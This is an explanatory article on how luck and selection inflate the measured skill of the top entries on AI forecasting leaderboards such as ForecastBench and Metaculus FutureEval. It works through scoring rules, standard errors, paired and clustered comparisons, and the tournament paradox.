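# Selection bias on AI forecasting leaderboards: how much of a winner's measured skill is luck

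## What does a forecasting leaderboard measure, and where does selection enter?

A forecasting leaderboard ranks AI systems, and sometimes people, by how accurate their probabilities for future events turned out to be. Researchers use these leaderboards to test whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can predict events as well as a skilled human. The scores reflect luck as well as skill, because each forecaster answers a limited number of questions and any of them can have an unlikely outcome. This luck matters little when looking at one forecaster alone, but it matters a good deal when hundreds of systems compete and attention goes to the top scorer, which has usually been lucky as well as good. The expected amount by which the winner's score overstates its skill is called selection inflation, or the winner's curse.

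### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement about the future. When the answer becomes known, the question resolves to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. ForecastBench, one of the two main leaderboards, began with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

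Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a central bank cutting interest rates in March and a 30% chance to a new rocket flying before June. The bank cuts rates, for a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the rocket doesn't fly, for a squared error of (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The average is 0.065, a good score. If the rocket had flown, the second error would have been 0.49 and the same forecasts would have averaged 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

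Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Raw Brier scores aren't comparable when forecasters answer different questions. Whether the sun will rise tomorrow is easier to forecast than who will win a close election, so a forecaster who gets mostly questions like the first will have the lower score. Leaderboards that run for years constantly have this problem, because new models arrive after old questions have resolved. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from each Brier score. For questions taken from prediction markets, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price. For the rest, a two-way fixed effects model estimates the difficulty of every question and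 the ability of every forecaster together, using the record of who answered what.

ForecastBench shows how much question difficulty can affect a raw score. Its human baseline is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the board's market scores and found that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market (lower is better). Their difficulty-adjusted score was therefore −0.0173, an edge of 0.0173 over the market. Across the whole pool of market questions, which was easier, the market price scored 0.0769. An AI system with a raw score of 0.080 on that pool would look better than the superforecasters despite having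 lost to the market.

The leaderboard now displays the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so perfect foresight gets 100% and always answering 50% gets 50%. The forecaster in the rocket example scores 74.5% if the rocket doesn't fly and 48.5% if it does. Because an adjusted score can be negative, the leaderboard first adds back the average difficulty of the question pool, which changes over time. Dominus noted that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The index ranks entries on a given day but is a poor guide to change over time.

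Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs the other main leaderboard, accounts for question difficulty by comparing forecasters with each other. Its peer score measures how much probability a forecaster put on what happened, relative to everyone else who answered the same question. The scale is logarithmic, with zero meaning average accuracy and higher scores being better. The bot tournaments use the "spot" version, which scores only the forecast standing when the question closes.

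### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which it relaunched and opened to outside entries in October 2025. Each two-week round has 500 questions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other 250 are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling templates from public data series, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over the coming month than the recent average, or whether a certain inflation measure will have risen in a year. The overall score weights the two kinds equally, however many of each have resolved, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

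ForecastBench's dataset questions can run from a week to ten years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved ones lean heavily towards short horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and has a stake in the comparison, but the skew is to be expected because the longest questions have not had time to resolve. A 2026 leaderboard score therefore largely measures near-term prediction.

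Entrants to the main board also see the market price of each market question from ten days before forecasts are due. Some models repeat it. Bastani and colleagues reported that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that led the AI entries in October 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly. Using a price well is a kind of skill, but a high market score on this board may reflect only that skill.

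There are three boards:

| Board | What it ranks | When an entry appears |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Models as their makers ship them, with no tools and no market price | After 50 days |
| Tournament | Any method at all, with the price supplied | After 50 days |
| Preliminary | Performance on dataset questions only | Once 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually about 10 days |

The institute chose 50 days because it found in its own analysis that estimating performance reliably takes about that long. It told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board. People who cite ForecastBench usually mean the tournament board.

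To enter ForecastBench, a team emails the institute for access, downloads the questions at midnight UTC on the due date and has 24 hours to upload its forecasts. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) allows any method and mentions no cap on the number of entries per team. Teams do send several, and in July 2026 one company, Torchcast, held the top three places on the preliminary board. Some teams enter anonymously, and visitors see their rows only after switching on a setting. By August 2026 the tournament board held 273 entries.

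### Metaculus FutureEval

FutureEval has a permanent leaderboard, on which Metaculus runs major models with one fixed prompt, and a series of tournaments for bots built by outsiders. The main tournament runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions, according to Metaculus (2026). A smaller one, MiniBench, runs every two weeks with about 60 automatically written questions. Developers may join late and change their bots during the season.

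In its spring 2026 season, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on 297 scored questions, which were yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numeric. Metaculus ran 65 bots itself, which shared a prompt of about thirty lines and differed in their language model and occasionally in how they searched for news. Differences among these bots come mostly from the model, so the bots are more useful for comparing models than for finding the best forecaster overall. Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their spot peer scores instead of the average, so that a bot could not win by being lucky on a handful of questions and skipping the rest.

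Metaculus picked ten professional forecasters for their record on the platform, and they answered 99 of the questions the bots answered. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots, which it chose using only the questions the professionals had not answered. The 99 shared questions were a holdout, meaning Metaculus used them only to score the bots it had already chosen. ForecastBench has no equivalent step for the top entry on its leaderboard.

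Metaculus's rules allow one prize-eligible bot per user in the tournament, but they don't rule out multiple entries from one company. Two bots with the startup Preseen's name finished second and fifth in spring. The field is also growing. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, counted 274 bots the following season.

### True skill and measured score

A variant is one version of a forecasting system, made up of a particular model, prompt and scaffold. The scaffold is the program around the model that searches for news, splits up questions and averages repeated runs. A variant's true skill is the average score it would get on an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind. Nobody can observe true skill, so the leaderboard shows a measured score, which is the variant's score on the questions that happened to come up, given how they happened to turn out.

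The gap between measured score and true skill can be large even for a flawless forecaster. A forecaster who says 70% on ten questions, each of which has a 70% chance of happening, has a true skill of 0.21 in Brier score. If nine of the ten events happen, the measured score is 0.13, which looks excellent. If only five happen, it is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. With hundreds of questions these swings are much smaller, but they don't disappear.

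For a forecaster chosen in advance, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and the measured score is right on average. But good luck makes a forecaster more likely to be picked by someone who has seen the scores, so the luck of the one they pick is good on average. Forecasting systems go through this kind of selection at several stages between development and news coverage.

### Where somebody picks the best score

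Selection first enters in private, when a team chooses which version of its forecaster to submit. The team tries various models, prompts and scaffolds, and runs a trial each time it scores a variant on a set of questions. Trials are cheap if the questions have already resolved and the team can hide the later news from its system, a practice called pastcasting. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gets 1,907 graded answers within hours of making a change, for around $2,000. Teams without such a collection can use old ForecastBench rounds, since the institute publishes its question sets and the resolved forecasts. A team would then naturally submit the variant that did best, and outsiders seldom learn how many others it tried.

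When a lab chooses a variant by its score on the lab's own tests, that score overstates the variant's skill, because the choice favors lucky variants as well as skilled ones. The luck doesn't carry over to the live score, which comes from new questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If the lab submits only that variant, its live score is a fair estimate of its skill, however many others it beat in the lab's tests. A company that advertises its pastcasting result is reporting the inflated score.

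Sorting the public leaderboard selects a best score again, this time from live results. One leaderboard has 273 rows and the other has 274 bots, so first place reflects some mix of skill and luck. A team with five similar entries has more chances at first place than a team with one. Anonymous entries are trials too, so a reader who counts only the visible rows will underestimate how many competitors the winner was selected from. Metaculus warns of this for its table of individual bots and professionals, noting that the more individuals it compares, the more likely it is that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

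For example, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary ForecastBench board in March 2026. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. Good Judgment called the reversal noise in a small sample. That is probably right about those three, since entries that people notice for their high scores can be expected to fall back. But the reversal does not rule out a general improvement in the models. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same board.

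Selection also enters when someone reports the results, because they can choose among boards, scores and dates as well as entries. ForecastBench has several boards, separate scores for market questions, dataset questions and both combined, and nightly updates. A report that an AI has passed the superforecasters for the first time selects one entry on one score, on the first night that any entry did so. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* led with the top system, from Cassi AI, and its place above the superforecasters on market questions. The same post cautioned that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the results fitted parity better than superiority. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, linked to that post to support the statement that AI forecasters "now equal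 or beat" top humans on traditional questions, but the sentence included neither caveat.

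## How noisy is a forecaster's score?

Luck can move a forecaster's score further when their results vary more from question to question, and less when they have answered more questions. The standard error combines these two factors into the typical distance between a measured score and true skill. For a forecaster chosen in advance, about two thirds of measured scores fall within one standard error of true skill, and about 95% fall within two. Selection inflation is a multiple of the standard error, so the standard error has to be estimated first.

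### From single questions to a standard error

On a single question, a forecaster's edge over the market is the squared error of the market price minus the squared error of the forecast. Suppose the market puts an event at 60%, a forecaster says 70%, and the true probability is 70%. If the event happens, the market's error is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.09, for an edge of 0.07. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.36 and 0.49, for an edge of −0.13. The event happens seven times in ten, so the expected edge is 0.01. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability loses to the market on three in ten such questions, and each loss is nearly twice as big as each win.

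Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derived the general rule in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that scores AI systems against prices on the prediction market Polymarket. If the forecast and the price differ by d and the event has probability q, the spread (standard deviation) of the edge on that question is 2d√(q(1 − q)). In the example this is 2 × 0.1 × √0.21 = 0.092, nine times the expected edge. A forecaster who copies the price has no spread and no edge. When the forecast equals q, the expected edge is d², while the spread grows only in proportion to d, so skill shows up fastest in large, justified disagreements with the market.

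Averaging over n independent questions divides the spread by √n, which gives the standard error. It takes 84 questions like the one above to bring the standard error down to the size of the edge.

Real questions have many different prices and nobody knows their true probabilities, so analysts estimate the noise from the results. Dominus used a bootstrap. For the superforecasters, it draws 57 times at random from their 57 resolved market questions, putting each question back after drawing it, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It averages the edge over the draw and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages ran from 0.0016 to 0.0354, around a measured edge of 0.0173.

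A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.0338 / 3.92 = 0.0086. Multiplying by √57 gives a per-question spread of 0.065. The superforecasters' measured edge is about twice its standard error. On a typical question, luck moved their result by almost four times that edge.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Raw Brier scores are much noisier than edges, because questions differ widely in difficulty. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models about 1,500 Polymarket questions that had resolved after June 2025, without web search or market prices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, with a 95% interval of 0.173 to 0.193. This implies a spread of about 0.2 per question, three times the spread of the superforecasters' edge. Much of that spread comes from the questions, since an unexpected upset gives every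 sensible forecaster a bad score.

In a paired comparison, two forecasters answer the same questions, and an analyst subtracts one's squared error from the other's on each question and averages the differences. The variance (the squared spread) of the difference is the sum of the two forecasters' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much their errors rise and fall together. Question difficulty that affects both forecasters equally cancels out.

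In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with an interval of 0.181 to 0.203. That interval overlaps with the one for Opus 4.1, but the paired comparison put the older model ahead by 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would have been about ±0.015 instead of ±0.008, and matching the paired precision would have taken roughly three and a half times as many questions. Pairing helped this much because the Claude models tended to miss on the same events, with an average correlation of 0.75 between two models' squared errors. On a general leaderboard for language models, unrelated to forecasting, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons.

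An edge over the market price is already a paired comparison, with the market as the second forecaster, which helps explain why its spread is so much smaller than 0.2. The spread is similar when two strong AI systems are compared. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that its own system led the best single model it tested by 0.010, with a margin of about ±0.003 on 1,810 shared questions. This implies a spread of about 0.065, although the rounding of the margin would allow anything from 0.054 to 0.076. The spread can vary, but this size seems typical of good forecasters who agree with their reference most of the time.

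Pairing requires forecasters to have answered the same questions, and on leaderboards they often haven't. The superforecasters answered a single round in July 2024, while the leading system, from Cassi AI, entered in May 2026 and answered later questions. Dominus put Cassi's market edge at 0.0220, with an interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403, so its standard error is 0.0089. Both can be paired with the market but not with each other, so the variances of their market edges add. The difference between those edges is 0.0047, less than half its standard error of √(0.0086² + 0.0089²) = 0.0124.

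Subtracting the market's error also doesn't make different sets of questions fully comparable. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's was higher by only about two thirds as much. Forecasters who get questions where the market's error is large will therefore tend to show a better edge. But correcting the superforecasters' result for their mix of questions changed it by only 0.0006, far less than the standard error of 0.0086.

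### When questions share an outcome

Dividing the spread by √n assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a single event can decide many questions. In September 2024, a careful forecaster of American politics in 2025 had to allow for either candidate winning the presidential election. Someone who assumed the eventual winner would win would have scored better across dozens of questions because of one lucky guess.

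Coin flips illustrate the problem. Suppose someone flips a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, each coin in a long visible series has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. If it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. A forecaster who can't see the hidden coin should give every visible coin a 50% chance of heads, for a Brier score of 0.25 (lower scores are better). A gambler who always says 2/3 expects a score of 0.222 if the hidden coin landed heads and 0.333 if it landed tails. The average is 0.278, which is worse than the forecaster's 0.25.

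Suppose the hidden coin lands heads and the gambler forecasts 1,000 visible coins. The gambler's edge over the 50% forecaster will be about 0.028, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.005, so the edge looks almost certainly real. But the gambler's true edge, averaged over many hidden coins, is −0.028. The standard error is too small because all 1,000 visible coins depend on a single flip of the hidden coin.

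Most related questions are less extreme than this. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before 2025. The answers were related because many would be yes if the strain spread and most would be no if health authorities contained it. The 15 questions therefore count as more than one independent question but fewer than 15. Metaculus proposed that each question in a group of N logically related questions get a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). A group of three then counts as 1.5 questions, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. The standard error uses the sum of the weights instead of the number of questions.

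The weights changed the rankings a good deal. When Metaculus applied them to a partly finished bot tournament, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, and another, which had forecast on more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus acknowledged that the weights are partly a matter of judgment.

Resampling whole clusters accounts for how strongly scores on related questions are correlated. The analyst groups related questions, such as all those about one election or one stock, and runs the bootstrap by drawing whole groups instead of single questions. If a forecaster tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, the average score varies more from draw to draw and the interval widens. Otherwise, the interval hardly changes.

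A standard approximation is that correlation within groups multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between edges within a group. With ten questions per group and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 500 questions carry as much information as 263 independent ones. Kotawala applied this to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine pairs of neighboring models were too close to separate when questions were treated as independent, compared with six when they were clustered by subject. Other sensible groupings gave counts from five to nine.

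On ForecastBench, the dataset questions probably need this treatment most. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and 509 asked about financial data from Yahoo, typically whether a stock would close higher on a later date. Stocks often rise and fall together. ForecastBench also takes forecasts on each dataset question for up to eight dates, so a jump in the first week can affect all of them.

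Dominus's bootstrap drew market questions one at a time, so the standard error of 0.0086 is right only if the superforecasters' 57 questions are unrelated. The superforecasters made all those forecasts in one round, less than four months before a presidential election, so some of the questions are probably related. If the 57 questions carried only as much information as 47 independent ones, the interval would be a tenth wider and its lower end would reach zero.

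Clustering doesn't help when one event, such as a pandemic, affects nearly every question, because the whole test period is then a single cluster. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecasting dates, so that any one election or crisis is an open question in only one of them.

### Two halves with unequal counts

ForecastBench gives its dataset and market halves equal weight, which keeps the more numerous dataset questions from dominating the overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the market questions in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting. However, equal weighting also makes the overall score noisier.

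If the spread is 0.065 in both halves, the superforecasters' 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions give standard errors of 0.0086 and 0.0028. The overall score is the average of the two halves, so its standard error is half of √(0.0086² + 0.0028²), or about 0.0045. Counting all 578 questions equally would give 0.0027. The overall score is therefore as noisy as a simple average over about 206 questions, and the market half accounts for 90% of its variance. Nobody has published the spread for the dataset half, but if it were twice as large, the market half would still account for about 70%.

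More dataset questions can't fix this. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error of the overall score would be 0.0043, half that of the market score. New AI entries have the same problem, because market questions can take a long time to resolve. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, counted about 250 resolved market questions per round for 2024–25 but only 40 to 100 for the 2026 rounds. Dominus counted up to 3,076 for entries that have taken part in many rounds, so luck can affect neighboring leaderboard scores by very different amounts.

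### How many questions it takes

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real edge of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many predictions it takes to reach that power when testing whether a forecaster beats the market, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number is (2.487 × spread / edge)². They assumed events with even odds and forecasts 15 percentage points away from the price, which makes the spread 0.15. Detecting an edge of 0.02 then takes about 350 predictions, an edge of 0.01 about 1,400, an edge of 0.008 about 2,200, and an edge of 0.003 about 15,500.

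That range of edges comes from a simulation. Foresight Arena had no live results to report, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov invented several forecasters, tuned them to Brier scores from earlier research, and ran each through 350 simulated questions. The three best had edges of 0.003 to 0.005, none statistically significant.

The 15-point gap may also be too pessimistic. The standard errors of those three simulated forecasters imply a spread of 0.065 to 0.069, close to the superforecasters' 0.065. With a spread of 0.065, the same formula gives about 410 to 2,900 predictions. The table shows the smallest edge detectable with 80% power for each number of questions, under both assumptions.

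| Questions | Number | Smallest edge, spread 0.065 | Smallest edge, spread 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions from one 2026 ForecastBench round | 40 to 100 | 0.026 to 0.016 | 0.059 to 0.037 |
| Superforecasters' market questions | 57 | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 season | 297 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| FutureSearch's resolved questions | 1,907 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Most market questions for any ForecastBench entry | 3,076 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

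The Metaculus and FutureSearch rows are rough because both include questions with numeric answers. All the rows assume independent questions and a forecaster chosen in advance, so the real thresholds are higher. A new ForecastBench entry's first round of market questions could be expected to show its edge only if that edge were about as large as the superforecasters'.

In the spring 2026 results from Metaculus, the winning bot's average score had a 95% interval of 15.2 to 22.6, and the tenth bot's was 9.2 to 18.6. All ten intervals include the range from 15.2 to 17.2, so the order within the top ten is weak evidence of who is better. Most of these bots answered nearly the same questions, so paired comparisons might show that some are better than others.

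Even with this much noise, the overall ranking is fairly stable. Vaticinus Research split the market questions in each of 25 ForecastBench rounds into random halves, ranked the models by Brier score on each half, and found an average correlation of 0.87 between the two rankings. The models ranged from weak ones from 2023 to the strongest of 2026, and a hundred questions are enough to reveal differences that large. The test is less informative about the top few places, where scores can differ by only a few thousandths. It also misses luck that comes from the news in a particular period, because both halves of a round cover the same weeks.

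## Why does the best of many entries look better than it is?

Selection inflation is the standard error times a factor that grows with the number of entries. This factor is easiest to calculate when all the entries are equally good.

### When every entry is equally good

Suppose N variants have the same true edge over the market, and each one's measured edge is that true edge plus a random error. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard error s. Averages over hundreds of questions are close to normal, even though scores on single questions aren't. Each error is then s × Z, where Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

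Because the true edges are equal, the top scorer is simply the variant with the largest Z. Over many repetitions of the contest, the average result is:

winner's measured edge = true edge + s × m(N)

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N normal draws, and the selection inflation is s × m(N).

The largest of N draws falls below a value x only if all N draws do, which has probability F(x)^N, where F(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. One draw is above zero half the time, the larger of two is above zero three quarters of the time, and the largest of 50 is below zero only once in about 10^15 contests. The average of the largest draw is m(N), which equals 1/√π, or about 0.56, for two entries. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (Michelen, 2019) notes that no formula of this kind is known for general N, so people compute it numerically.

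The table's multipliers for up to 200 entries come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last two come from the approximation m(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

| Entries | Multiplier m(N) | Inflation if s = 0.00325 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
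| 2 | 0.56 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0050 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.0073 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0082 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.0089 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0105 |

The standard error in the last column is for 400 independent questions with a per-question spread of 0.065 (0.065 / √400 = 0.00325). If 50 equally good variants answer those questions, the winner will look about 0.0073 better than it is. Even if all 50 did no better than the market, the winner would show an edge of about 0.0073, which is more than any of the simulated forecasters in *Foresight Arena* had. This inflation varies little from one contest to the next. By Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula for the spread of the maximum, it would fall between about 0.006 and 0.009 in roughly two thirds of contests.

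The multiplier grows slowly because large errors are rare. One normal draw in 44 exceeds 2, one in 741 exceeds 3, and one in about 31,600 exceeds 4. Each extra standard error of luck therefore takes many times more entries than the last. With a million entries, the multiplier is only about 4.9.

The multiplier is also at most √(2 ln N), even when the errors are correlated. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a proof, which starts from the fact that for any positive t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all entries. Each term in that sum has an expected value of e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln N)/t + ts²/2, which equals s√(2 ln N) when t = √(2 ln N)/s. For 50 entries, this ceiling is 2.80 standard errors, while the multiplier for independent entries is 2.25. Variants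 that share a language model tend to have similar errors, which usually lowers the multiplier further.

The number of questions affects the inflation in the winner's score more than the number of entries does. Going from 50 entries to 500 raises the inflation by about 35%, while going from 400 questions to 100 doubles it. Ten entries on 100 questions produce about as much inflation as 500 entries on 400 questions.

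The calculation holds even if the variants are identical, so a company can gain by entering the same system several times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and found that several entries gave an advantage even when the models were identical. In its simulation, a company that privately tested ten variants and kept the best gained about 100 points. The bias also extends below first place. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that, among equally good models, scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

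### When some entries are better than others

The winner's score is most inflated when all entries are equally skilled. An entry that is far better than the rest finishes first whether its luck is good or bad, so its score is right on average, as it would be if someone had chosen the entry in advance. When many entries are close, luck determines which of them finishes first.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With no gap between the values, the inflation is 0.85 standard errors, as the formula for equal entries predicts. It falls to 0.54 with a gap of one standard error between neighbors, 0.21 with a gap of two, and 0.07 with a gap of three.

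For a larger field, suppose that true skill also follows a bell curve. Then the spread of the measured scores comes partly from skill and partly from luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that try out changes to themselves and keep the best-scoring one, gives the inflation as:

(1 − h²) × (spread of measured scores) × m(N)

h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true skill. On average, the winner's measured score is m(N) standard deviations above the field's average. A share h² of that lead is skill, and the rest is luck that won't recur on new questions.

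Suppose the true skills of the 50 variants in the earlier example have a spread of 0.00325, the same as the standard error. Half of the variance in measured scores then comes from skill and half from noise. The measured scores have a spread of 0.0046, so the inflation is 0.5 × 0.0046 × 2.25 = 0.0052, which is still most of the 0.0073 for equally skilled variants. If the spread of true skill were three times as large, about 0.010, the inflation would be 0.0023.

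### Inflation and lost skill

Picking the top scorer can also mean picking the wrong entry. Lost skill is the gap between the true skill of the best entry in the field and the true skill of the one that won. The same model gives both quantities for 50 variants and 400 questions:

| Spread of true skill | Inflation of the winner's score | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0073 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0070 | 0.0016 |
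| 0.00325 | 0.0052 | 0.0021 |
| 0.010 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |

The winner's score overstates its skill most when all the variants are equally skilled, but choosing the winner then loses no skill because no other variant was better. When skills are far apart, the winner is usually the best variant or close to it. The skill lost by choosing the winner instead of the best variant is greatest when skills differ moderately, and in this example it never exceeds about 0.0022.

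On average, lost skill can't be larger than inflation. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) compares the winner with the entry that is truly best. The inflation of the winner's score is the sum of three gaps:

- the winner's measured score minus the best entry's measured score, which is never negative, because the winner has the top score;
- the best entry's measured score minus its own true skill, which averages zero, because the best entry is the best whatever its luck;
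- the best entry's true skill minus the winner's, which is the lost skill.

Average inflation therefore equals the average margin by which the winner outscored the truly best entry, plus the average skill lost when a weaker entry wins. For three entries whose true skills are one standard error apart, the inflation is 0.54 standard errors, of which 0.22 is margin and 0.32 is lost skill.

These quantities are easy to confuse. Smith and Winkler's original 2006 table gave the inflation in that case as 0.22. They changed it to 0.54 after a reader, Tim Nieman, reported a problem, which they attributed to an error in their simulation. The old figures match the margin alone, so the simulation apparently compared the winner's score with the best option's true value instead of the winner's.

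*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says the curse is that the estimate of the result is too optimistic, "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions". If every entry's score is equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best one to pick, but it may not be when some scores depend more on luck than others.

### A contest that the best forecasters never win

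Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest between 300 forecasters on 100 questions. The true probabilities were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each. Each contestant had a fixed error size, and these sizes rose in equal steps from zero to 30 percentage points. Each forecast was the true probability plus or minus the contestant's error, with the sign decided by a coin flip and the result cut off at 0% and 100%. The contestant with the lowest total squared error won.

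In contests between two forecasters, the more accurate one usually won. A perfect forecaster beat one with a 10-point error 87% of the time. But when all 300 forecasters competed, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the few most accurate never won.

In *Competing in a Prediction Tournament*, Den Rooijen (2026) ran the same contest 100,000 times. With equal chances, each contestant would have won about 333 times. The perfect forecaster never won, while a contestant with a 5-point error won 318 times, one with a 10-point error 896, one with a 15-point error 524 and one with a 20-point error 205.

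If every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster always answers 50% and gets exactly 25 points of squared error over 100 questions. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random expects 26 points, which is worse, but their total typically varies by about 1 point, so they have around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among 300 contestants with various error sizes, some will be very lucky, and Aldous estimated that the winning score would be around 23. The perfect forecaster can't match that because luck doesn't affect their score.

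The same reasoning gives the error size most likely to win. If a contestant's forecasts are off by d, their average Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by d², and the standard error of that gap over n questions is d/√n. With luck of z standard errors, they beat the perfect forecaster by zd/√n − d², which is largest when d = z/(2√n). For 100 questions and luck of 2 to 2.5 standard errors, this error is 10 to 12.5 points, close to the winners' errors in the simulations. For 400 questions, it is half as large. MacKay (2025) similarly calculated in *Who has the best probabilities?* that someone whose forecasts are 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, but only 2% over 400.

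Aldous's result is about who wins, and the winner's true skill is closer to the perfect forecaster's than that result might suggest. When every probability is 50%, a winner with a 10-percentage-point error has a true skill of 0.26 (lower is better), which is 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster's 0.25. If the winning score is 23 points, or 0.23 per question, it makes the winner look 0.03 better than they are. Still, 0.01 is not negligible on a forecasting leaderboard, as it equals the lead that FutureSearch reported for its system over the best single model.

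MacKay describes a contest in the University of York's mathematics department, where staff forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002 over a head of department who had been copying bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so MacKay attributed the win to luck.

### Which assumptions drive the paradox

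The extreme result depends on the field including nearly perfect forecasters. As Aldous raised everyone's error by 5, 10 and then 15 points, the most accurate contestants became the most likely to win, although they won less often than one might guess. When the best contestants are 15 points off, luck can already help them a lot, and any further error lowers a contestant's chance of winning more than the extra luck raises it. Aldous concluded that winning is strong evidence of superior skill only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. On real questions, nobody can directly check how close the best forecasters are to those probabilities.

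The number and kind of questions also matter. Van der Eng (2025), in *Analysis of the Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found that true probabilities near 50% strengthen the paradox and those near 0% or 100% weaken it. This fits the explanation, since nearly certain outcomes leave less room for luck. Changing the scoring rule affected who won but didn't remove the paradox. Aldous had found a stronger effect when contestants' errors varied in size from question to question, but van der Eng found that this made no difference.

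Aldous considered the assumption of independent errors the least realistic. In the simulation, the errors of the 300 contestants are unrelated, so someone's errors are likely to lean toward the actual outcomes by luck. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be too high or too low together, so such a lucky combination of errors is less likely. Language models are a clear example, as Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the squared errors of different Claude models. The paradox is therefore probably weaker on AI leaderboards than in the simulation.

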